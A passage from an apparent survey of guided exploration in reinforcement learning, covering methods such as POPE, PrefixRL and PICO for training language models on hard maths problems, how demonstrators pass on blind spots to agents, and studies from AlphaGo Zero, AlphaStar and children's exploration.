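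Problems that a model cannot yet solve are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set, with 32 attempts at each. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a small open model with four billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest systems, but any model faces the same difficulty on problems hard enough for it.

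### More randomness and easier problems

One way to encourage exploration is to add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. When Qu and colleagues added one, the model's choices became increasingly random, but it solved about as few of the hard problems as before. A solution usually depends on an idea that takes many tokens to express, and random changes to single tokens rarely produce such an idea. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) reports that two objectives meant to encourage exploration produced less varied answers than plain GRPO.

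Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. This did not help either, because the model still has to solve the problem once to get a reward.

Adding easier problems to the training set, in the hope that skills learned on them will carry over, can make a model worse at hard ones. When Qu and colleagues trained the model on 256 hard problems alone, it solved them in 13.6% of attempts. That figure fell to 8.2% when they mixed in 256 easy problems, and to 2.2% with about 1,000. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, which slows progress on those where it doesn't. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, the model took much longer to learn the hard problem when the easy one was unrelated to it.

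### Starting from the opening of a solution

POPE, which stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, appeared in January 2026. It gives the model enough help to succeed occasionally:

1. Choose hard problems by counting successes, as in the test for an exploration obstacle. Qu and colleagues kept only problems that the model failed in all of 128 attempts.
2. Take a human-written solution to each problem and cut it off at several evenly spaced points. Find the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
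3. Give the model the problem and the opening, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided problems, which include the opening, and unguided ones, which don't. Easy problems can be added to the mix.

The reward applies only to what the model writes. It never learns to reproduce the human text.

These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model trained on the hard problems, but not on the 2025 problems from AIME and HMMT, which are American mathematics competitions for school students.

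| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, within 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with openings (POPE) | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
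| Copying full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Copying openings with the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

The openings raised the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts by about 10 percentage points. They also removed most of the harm from mixing in easy problems. Outside the training set, the benefit depended on the test. Nearly all of the improvement on AIME, from 48% to 62%, came from the easy problems, and the openings added 0.1 points. On HMMT, which is usually harder, the openings raised success in a single attempt by 3.4 points and success within 16 attempts from 60% to 70%.

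### Why copying the same solutions works worse

Copying the full solutions made the model worse at both competitions than it had been before training. Human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning, which is long and includes checks and second thoughts. When Qu and colleagues trained the model long enough to fit the solutions closely, it memorised them and lost the variety it needed for later exploration. When they stopped early, it could not write reliably in either style. Copying the solutions before reinforcement learning brought almost no improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

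Copying demonstrations can work if they are closer to the model's own reasoning. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger reasoning model to write the demonstrations and a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a tutor with access to a human-written solution. When the larger model got stuck, the tutor cut its text back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint in the same style. If it was still stuck, the tutor gave stronger hints, from naming the next goal to carrying out a single step.

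A small model then learned to copy the finished texts. It solved 64.4% of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, compared with 60.6% for the same model trained on unedited texts. Its average score on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. The proof scores are very low, but the method works for proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check.

### How guided practice carries over

POPE gives the model the opening of a solution that it could not have started itself, then trains it to finish the solution. It may not be obvious why this helps when the model is no longer given the opening.

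Suppose the model finds the key idea for a problem in 1% of attempts and carries it out correctly in 2% of those. It then solves the problem in 0.02% of attempts, so a group of 32 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing a success. Guided practice supplies the idea, much like starting a robot partway through a demonstration, and the model gets better at carrying it out. If it now succeeds half the time once it has the idea, its unguided success rate is 0.5%, and about one group in seven contains a success. Ordinary training can then make the model more likely to find the idea.

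Qu and colleagues add that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so even a guided attempt may restate or rework the opening. The model then practises from places closer to the start, which it has a better chance of reaching without help.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the opening. It became better at guided problems but solved fewer unguided ones, as the explanation predicts. The changed instruction may also have affected its reasoning in other ways, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

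### Reusing the model's own successes

In *Reuse your FLOPs* (January 2026), Setlur, Wang and colleagues introduced PrefixRL, which needs no human solutions. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each. They cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through and added each opening to its problem, which gave 3,000 guided problems. The model then trained on these and the 1,000 originals, but was not trained to reproduce the openings.

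The search uses a lot of compute. If a problem takes 1,000 attempts to solve, ordinary training would need about 1,000 attempts to get one useful group. PrefixRL makes those attempts only once and can then start every later guided attempt from a promising point.

Even including the search, PrefixRL needed about half as much compute as the strongest alternative to reach the same success rate on the training problems. That alternative copied the correct answers before starting reinforcement learning. With equal compute, PrefixRL's final success rate was about 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for a small Qwen model. On AIME 2025, Llama's single-attempt success rate rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

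Training only on guided problems also improved performance on unguided ones, though this took longer when the openings were very long. The model could also move away from the methods it was shown. On one problem, many openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's guided answers did too. As training continued, it used the theorem less and turned to a different one that had appeared in under 2% of its answers. It made the same change when working without an opening. Setlur and colleagues take this as evidence that training on guided problems changes how the model approaches the original ones, as well as teaching it to join its own start to a practised ending.

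### Correcting for the missing hint

Guided practice can also teach a model to depend on the guidance. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) gives a toy example with two ways to answer a problem. A shortcut always works with a hint and never without it, while a sound method works 30% of the time in both cases. Training with the hint therefore favours the shortcut.

Their method, released in July 2026, multiplies the usual training signal for each token by a weight:

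probability of the token without the hint ÷ probability of the token with the hint

If the model would write a token with probability 0.5 given the hint and 0.4 without it, the weight is 0.8 and the token keeps most of its credit. If the hint reveals a step and so raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the weight is 0.002.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for whole answers, the average weight of a guided success is p/q, where p is the success rate without the hint and q is the rate with it. The average weight of a guided failure is (1 − p)/(1 − q). If p is 0.1% and q is 50%, successes keep 0.2% of their weight and failures count about twice as much. On the hardest problems, the exact correction would therefore remove nearly all the credit for the successes the hint was meant to produce. The working version corrects more gently, one token at a time, but the proof that the correction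 is unbiased applies to whole answers.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on problems from the MATH dataset that each model had failed 64 times. They also implemented their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL for comparison. The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt across three other sets of problems.

| Parameters | Base model | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
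|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26.8% | 27.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | 22.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.2% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO did best at every model size, but its lead over POPE is small and comes mostly from one of the three test sets, Gaokao2023. With 16 attempts, the two methods tied at 51.4% for the largest model. The results for the smaller models come from a single training run each. PrefixRL may also be at a disadvantage, because this version used openings from the dataset's reference solutions rather than the model's own successful attempts.

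On the hard training problems, however, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 6.1% in one attempt after training with POPE and only 1.3% after training with Off-Context GRPO. This gap is consistent with the correction removing much of the credit for guided successes. Off-Context GRPO may be the better choice for improving a small model's general skill, and POPE for making progress on a particular set of hard problems.

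### Newer ways to phase out the help

Work from September and October 2026 mostly aims to give less help or withdraw it sooner. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), the model writes its own hints and gradually moves to solving problems without them, because skills learned with hints can otherwise remain dependent on them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces explanations only when the model fails, and makes them stronger if it keeps failing. *MOER* (2026) shortens the openings during training. The model always succeeded more often with them than without, but the gap steadily narrowed.

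*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICO, a method that uses no openings. If every attempt by the model being trained (the student) fails, PICO produces one more with the help of a small teacher model that can see an expert solution. At each step, it keeps only the tokens that both models rank highly, then chooses among them using the student's probabilities. This lets the teacher steer the answer without making the student write tokens to which it assigns very low probability. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces one of the failures, so the group includes a success to learn from.

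PICO rescued up to 80% of groups in which every attempt had failed. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.0% over six sets of problems with PICO and 27.9% with plain GRPO. When Wang and colleagues had the teacher alone write the extra attempt, the average on four mathematics tests fell from 37.2% to 33.8%, so matching the attempt to the student's own habits seems to matter. They did not compare PICO with POPE or Off-Context GRPO.

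### Does the training add new abilities?

A common objection is that reinforcement learning only *sharpens* a language model, making it more likely to give answers it could already find. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only one.

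*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern across several families of models, and concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning. Consistent with this, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) found that ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points across five models.

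But sharpening doesn't fully explain what ordinary training adds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose success on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers brought no such gain. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens, yet success reached 18.4%. The base model could therefore choose most of the tokens itself, but it needed the trained model for a few choices it would not have made alone.

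Guidance more clearly affects which problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds, each time having them copy a teacher model's solutions to just 20 problems near the limit of their ability and then applying reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. With PrefixRL, the share of training problems solved within 32 attempts also kept rising after it had levelled off with other methods.

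Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on what one means by "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking it can already produce any solution. PrefixRL even starts from correct answers that the base model found by itself. The base model had failed 128 times on POPE's hard problems, but it solved them in 0.6% of attempts when Qu and colleagues tested it again.

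A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is out of reach in practice, and guided training can help a model find some of these solutions. The evidence doesn't establish that guided training teaches entirely new kinds of reasoning. Qu and colleagues expect that the opening of a solution may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

### How much of the help must come from people

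For problems with checkable answers, people often don't need to write the guidance. PrefixRL uses the model's own successes, and it worked about as well when Llama received openings from a Qwen model. Cai and colleagues used a teacher model to write demonstrations. But Agrawal and colleagues found that hints from a frontier model did no better than hints the model being trained wrote for itself. Both kinds of hint could draw on a reference solution, which may have mattered more than which model wrote them.

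Most of these methods still depend on human work. PICO's teacher sees expert solutions, and the tutor in Mahdavi and colleagues' study relies on solutions people had posted online. Even with those solutions and the strongest hints, the reasoning model never finished 370 of the 2,500 problems. Someone also has to supply the correct answers for the reward, or another reliable way to recognise success.

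As with robots, it makes sense to let the model search first, then try a stronger model, and ask a specialist for the first few lines of a solution only if further search would cost more than the specialist's time.

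## How guidance passes on the demonstrator's blind spots

A specialist who writes the first lines of a solution chooses a method, and the agent then practises that method more than any other. If the specialist overlooked a better method, the agent may overlook it too. Whether the agent later finds it depends on the kind of blind spot it inherited and on how training uses the specialist's help.

### Five ways to inherit a gap

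A *blind spot* is a kind of situation in which a person errs, or which they never consider, without knowing it. An operator who teaches a robot to insert pegs could pass one on in at least five ways:

1. The operator never visits some states, such as those that follow a dropped peg.
2. The operator never tries some options. Someone who always pushes straight down won't discover that a slight twist works better.
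3. The operator's habits come along with the skill. If the operator pauses before each insertion to check a screen, the robot learns to pause too, although it has nothing to check.
4. The operator uses a cue that the agent cannot see. Someone who lets go on hearing a click leaves a robot without a microphone to guess the moment.
5. The operator doesn't notice that the robot needs help. If the peg scratches the far side of the socket, out of view, nobody takes over and the robot keeps doing it.

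More demonstrations from the same operator won't fill most of these gaps, because that person would leave out the same things again. Demonstrations from a second operator with different habits might fill them.

A missed intervention is the hardest error to find afterwards because it leaves no correction in the data. People tend to take over when progress stalls, so they are less likely to step in when a robot is making steady progress towards a bad result. Training methods that treat the absence of intervention as approval, such as Expert Intervention Learning, would then reinforce the mistake.

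### A route worth 0.7 and a route worth 1.0

The effect of an untried option is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose there are two routes to a goal. The demonstrator's usual route pays 0.7 and the other pays 1.0, but the demonstrator takes the better one only once in 1,000 runs. Many training methods, including common ones for language models, start the agent as a copy of the demonstrator and penalise it for departing from that copy. The agent then maximises

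expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the agent's policy and π_ref is the copy, known as the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the agent's own choices, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form, which *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives with 1/β written as η:

π(route) ∝ π_ref(route) × exp(reward/β).

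At β = 0.1, the usual route has a weight of 0.999 × e⁷, or about 1,096, and the better one has a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22. The agent therefore takes the better route in 22 out of 1,118 runs, which is about 2%. The result changes quickly with β:

| β | How much the reward favours the better route, e^(0.3/β) | Share of runs on the better route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 times | 2% |
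| 0.05 | 403 times | 29% |
| 0.03 | 22,026 times | 96% |

Switching completely to the better route incurs a penalty of β × ln 1,000, or 6.9β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, more than the 0.3 the agent would gain. At β = 0.03 it is 0.21, so switching is worthwhile.

If the demonstrator never took the better route, that route has zero weight at every β, so the agent never takes it either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the general version for tasks where the only outcomes are success and failure. If the reference policy never succeeds, the best penalised policy is the reference policy itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that weakening the penalty doesn't help, because as β approaches zero the agent settles on the best option the reference policy includes.

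In practice, a neural network that copies a person usually gives some tiny probability to actions the person never took, so the better route may be very unlikely but not impossible. The penalty can still keep the agent from taking it often. If the copy takes the better route once in a million runs, the agent takes it only about 2% of the time, even at β = 0.03. The formula also describes the end of training, and the agent has to find the route first. An agent that starts out taking it once in 1,000 runs has only a 39% chance of trying it in its first 500.

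Using several demonstrators changes the result considerably. If one demonstrator in 20 always takes the better route and the rest never do, the agent takes that route about 51% of the time at β = 0.1, up from 2% before.

### Why guiding exploration is riskier than labelling data

A person who guides exploration influences which examples exist. If nobody tries an option, there are no examples of it to correct the person's error, whereas in a fixed set of labeled examples, correct labels can outweigh a wrong one.

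The agent's confidence then depends on where the person went. Suppose the 0.7 means that the usual route succeeds in 70% of runs. After 10,000 runs, the agent's estimate of that rate is accurate to within about half a percentage point. For the other route, which is better, its critic has to extrapolate from runs that didn't take it. If every copy of the critic makes the same error, an uncertainty trigger will miss it.

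The problem is worse when an alternative takes practice, because the agent judges the alternative by how well it can carry it out now. Suppose the other route yields a reward of 0.2 at first and 1.0 only after 500 practice runs. An agent that takes this route 2% of the time would need 25,000 runs in total to practise it 500 times. Long before then, it would have learned that the route yields less than its usual 0.7 and stopped taking it. Removing the penalty then wouldn't help, since the agent would already have learned from its own experience to prefer the usual route.

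Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Their agent avoided getting stuck on ground units by learning from people who used both. A single teacher who used only ground units would have left it stuck on them.

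### Copying the wrong cue

An agent can go wrong even when it sees everything the person sees, because a recording shows what the person did but not why. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that copies the driver can predict braking very accurately from the light. When that policy drives, it doesn't start braking, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to base its braking on the pedestrians instead, and drives better.

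This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from the problem of hidden cues because in causal confusion the expert and the agent have the same information.

Policies trained on demonstrations often learn to repeat the expert's previous action. If a driver switches between stopping and going once every 50 video frames, a policy that only repeats the last action matches the recordings 98% of the time, but it would never start or stop when driving on its own. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it widespread in policies that see a history of observations.

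De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion on Mountain Car, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In each, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but only one received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When they controlled the game or robot, the network without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other network but played worse.

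In a realistic driving simulator, too, better accuracy on recordings did not mean better driving. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the stronger evidence.

Practice with a reward can correct the confusion. De Haan and colleagues' method works like this:

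1. Train one network to copy the expert while hiding a random selection of its inputs, and tell it which ones are hidden.
2. Run it with different selections and record the total reward of each run.
3. Use linear regression to estimate whether each input helps or hurts, and keep those that help.

With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible selections, so the method assumes that each input contributes separately. On Mountain Car and the hopping robot, it found the right inputs within tens of runs. Asking the expert about selected states also helped on those two tasks but not on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of reward. In all these tests the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves, and real camera images may not separate so neatly into inputs to keep or drop.

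Larger models still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore the written instruction, and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix. It also describes a network in which copying one input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some earlier work attributes the problem to feedback between a policy's errors and the states it visits next, not to a misunderstanding of causes.

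Asking people to compare runs doesn't avoid the problem either. The survey describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's preferences were confused in the same way, even with many comparisons. A confused reward is more serious than a confused policy, because an agent that practises with it gets better at the wrong thing.

### Teachers with a handicap

In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011) measured the harm from a poor teacher by deliberately making a good one worse. They used a simulated soccer game in which three players try to keep the ball away from two others. The player with the ball can hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one, and the reward is the time the team keeps possession.

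A person played 20 rounds, and a program summarised their choices as a short list of rules. The agent followed the rules often at first and less as training went on, while learning from its own play. In one version, the person couldn't pass to the farther teammate. In another, the game ran about five times faster than normal, so the person had little time to react. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

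| Teacher | Teacher's average round | Agent's final average round | Agent's total over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3 seconds | 380 |
| Normal play | 10.5 seconds | 15.7 seconds | 423 |
| No passes to the farther teammate | 5.2 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 404 |
| Fast game | 4.3 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 401 |

The total is the sum of the agent's hourly averages over 30 simulated hours, so faster learning raises it. Both handicaps slowed the agent down, but it recovered from never having seen the longer pass, and the final scores did not differ significantly between the three teachers.

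The conditions were favourable because the agent had only three actions to choose from, earned reward for every moment of possession, and took a random action 10% of the time. The fading guidance probably helped too. When Taylor and colleagues used the rules in other ways, such as a fixed bonus for the recommended action, some agents started well but then improved less, apparently because they were stuck with a mediocre strategy. The researchers never saw this when the guidance faded. The soccer game also contained a hidden cue, since the person watched a moving picture of the field while the agent received 13 distances and angles, but the agent still learned well.

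An agent does worse when it copies a poor teacher without learning which actions pay off. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. An operator in a motion-capture suit took over when the robot was about to fail. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled their hands back at first, because their posture didn't match the robot's. HG-DAgger, which simply copies the takeovers, produced a hesitant robot that did worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

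ROVE's own method trains a critic to separate the operator's awkward first movements from the useful recovery that follows. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and the end of the awkward stage carries a penalty of 500, so the critic learns to give a low rating to getting into that position. It also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than it predicted than to those that are worse. The policy then learns to favour actions the critic rates highly. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. Each round also added data, so better use of the corrections explains only part of the rise.

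AI teachers also pass on habits. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, each trained on solutions from one of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1's solutions often jump from one idea to the next without following any of them far. The student trained on them was 12% more likely to follow one new proposal with another than the student trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions. Many of these jumps add nothing to the final answer.

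### Children and a squeaking toy

People also explore less after a lesson. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. An adult told one group "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult broke off to attend to something else. For a third group, the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played alone.

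| What the adult did | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasonable. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and expects a helpful teacher to show both 90% of the time. If the teacher shows only one, the chance of a second falls to 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%. If an adult instead finds a function by accident, or has to leave after showing one, the child has no such evidence and the chance stays at 50%.

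A second experiment, with 64 children, fits this explanation. Children who overheard another child being taught tried about as few kinds of action (3.9) as those taught directly (3.1). Those who overheard an adult being taught tried 5.3, perhaps because they assumed a lesson for an adult would leave out different things. They may also have paid less attention to it.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of the study with 148 children in Hungary and a new toy. Children who were given a demonstration as a lesson tried 4.4 kinds of action, compared with 6.2 when the adult broke off the demonstration. In a new condition, children first found a function by themselves, and then the adult told them that this was how to play with the toy. They tried 5.8 kinds of action, although they spent as large a share of their time on the approved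 function as the children who had watched a lesson. The differences in how many functions the children found were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function by themselves, so the groups that explored first may have included more adventurous children.

Most reinforcement learning agents don't model what a teacher would have shown them, so they can't reason as these children did. The studies are therefore weak evidence about algorithms but better evidence about demonstrators, who were often pupils once. Someone who learned a task from an instructor may have tried few alternatives, and would pass on the instructor's blind spots as well as their own. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest delaying a lesson until the learner has explored, which also makes sense for machines unless the reward is so sparse that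 the learner would find nothing alone.

### Go without human games

The best-known case of an agent doing better without human examples is in the board game Go. The program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program 100–0 after three days of training.

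That score exaggerates the harm from human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and learning algorithm. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and type of network, but with human games and hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. This result still doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the inputs.

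Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero ever did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations unknown to human players. It was also slow to learn *ladders*, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, so by learning without human games it missed some useful lessons as well as some bad ones.

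Go suits this approach unusually well. The program knew the rules exactly and simulated 1,600 continuations before each move. This search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network could improve by learning from them. Although the reward comes only at the end, one side wins every game, so even two random players produce a success to learn from, whereas a robot moving a peg at random may never produce one.

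### StarCraft with human games

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that Vinyals and colleagues built, is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The game offers about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and hides much of what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players in the top 22% from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for departing from the imitation policy, much like the agent in the two-route example. Some of its training games also rewarded it for following a strategy drawn from a human game.

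Vinyals and colleagues tested what each use of human data contributed, using a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. They reported ratings on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with the penalty | 1,400 |
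| The same with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the score from copying alone when there was no penalty for departing from human play, probably because training then lost much of the variety in the human games. All these runs were limited to ten billion steps, so they don't rule out that an agent could eventually learn the game without human data.

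The full AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players, while the version trained only to copy human games outranked 84%. Training that always pulled AlphaStar towards human play therefore didn't limit it to the level of its typical teacher. The number of teachers probably helped, just as one dissenting demonstrator in 20 makes a large difference in the two-route example. Hundreds of thousands of games contain many strategies that any one player would never try. AlphaStar also played against agents trained to find its weaknesses, which gave it feedback that recorded games couldn't provide.

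### When the bias fades and when it persists

Inherited bias tends to be temporary when the agent keeps trying alternatives, can carry them out well enough to see their value, and receives a reward that measures the difference. The soccer agents met all these conditions, as did R2D3 when it found a bug its demonstrators had never used. The robots in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study also met them in many states, where they ended up preferring different actions from the ones people had supplied.

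| What the agent inherits | Likely to fade if | Likely to persist if |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of some states | The agent reaches them in its own practice | It only copies, or a safety rule keeps it out |
| Options nobody tried | Guidance fades and the first clumsy attempts already pay | A strong penalty stays in place, or the option pays only after long practice |
| Habits | The reward counts what they cost, such as time | The reward ignores them |
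| Reliance on a cue it cannot see | Another input carries the same information | Nothing it observes separates the cases |
| Failures nobody noticed | The reward registers them | The same person also judges success |

The last row is the most worrying because more training can't help. If the operator can't see the scratch on the socket and also labels each run as a success or failure, the robot receives full reward for runs that scratch the socket. An independent measurement, such as an inspection of the finished part, would allow the reward to account for the damage.

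How long guidance lasts affects whether the agent explores options the demonstrator never tried. If guidance fades before the agent can succeed reliably, the agent may lose the demonstrated skill. If it lasts until the agent has mastered the demonstrated method, every alternative will look poor by comparison, even when the agent is no longer penalised for departing from the demonstrations. Showing several methods from the start, as AlphaStar's recordings did, avoids much of this difficulty because the agent can practise all of them.

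Some habits inherited from demonstrators are worth keeping. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first copying worked solutions, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the next version on thousands of examples written in a more conversational, human style before reinforcement learning began. The reward for correct answers did not encourage readability, so readability had to come from people.

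## Finding and limiting inherited blind spots

When an agent inherits a blind spot from a person, neither is likely to detect it. To find it, someone has to compare the agent's behaviour with outside evidence, such as the judgement of a person who observes more than the agent does.

### An ambulance the simulator left out

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it cannot tell a scene with an ambulance from one without, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator won't help. Teaching the car to pull over in every scene that looks the same to it would make it stop in ordinary traffic. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and learn where the car should ask for help.

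Each state in the car's representation can stand for many real situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state s a blind spot if the car's action is unacceptable in at least one of them:

B(s) = 1 if A(s_real, π(s)) = 1 for some real situation s_real that looks like s.

Here π(s) is the car's action, and A is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for an acceptable one. A bad habit copied from a person also fits this definition if someone would judge the action unacceptable.

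One unacceptable verdict proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable verdicts can prove that it is safe. For example, if one in ten of the situations that look like that state contains an ambulance, five random checks have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no ambulance, and it takes 22 checks to bring that chance below 10%.

### From noisy labels to a request for help

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways to collect labels, each of which can mislead the agent differently.

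| Feedback | How it works | What can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | The reviewer judges the agent's action in random states | An acceptable verdict may not hold for every situation that looks the same |
| Random actions | The reviewer acts in random states, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently | As above, and harmless differences look like errors |
| Demonstrations | The agent makes the same comparison along the reviewer's own route | As above, and the labels cover only states the reviewer visits |
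| Reviewed demonstrations | The reviewer also judges each action that differed | Harmless differences no longer count, but the other two problems remain |
| Corrections | The reviewer watches the agent and interrupts unacceptable actions | The verdicts may not hold for lookalikes, and they cover only the agent's route |

The method then turns these labels into a map of likely blind spots:

1. *Aggregate the labels.* The Dawid–Skene algorithm starts with the average label for each state. It estimates how often safe states and blind spots receive each label, uses those rates to reclassify the states, and repeats until the answers settle. With direct verdicts, it also knows that a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label.
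2. *Oversample the blind spots.* Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could score well by calling everything safe. The method repeats the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common, then trains a classifier on the features the agent can see.
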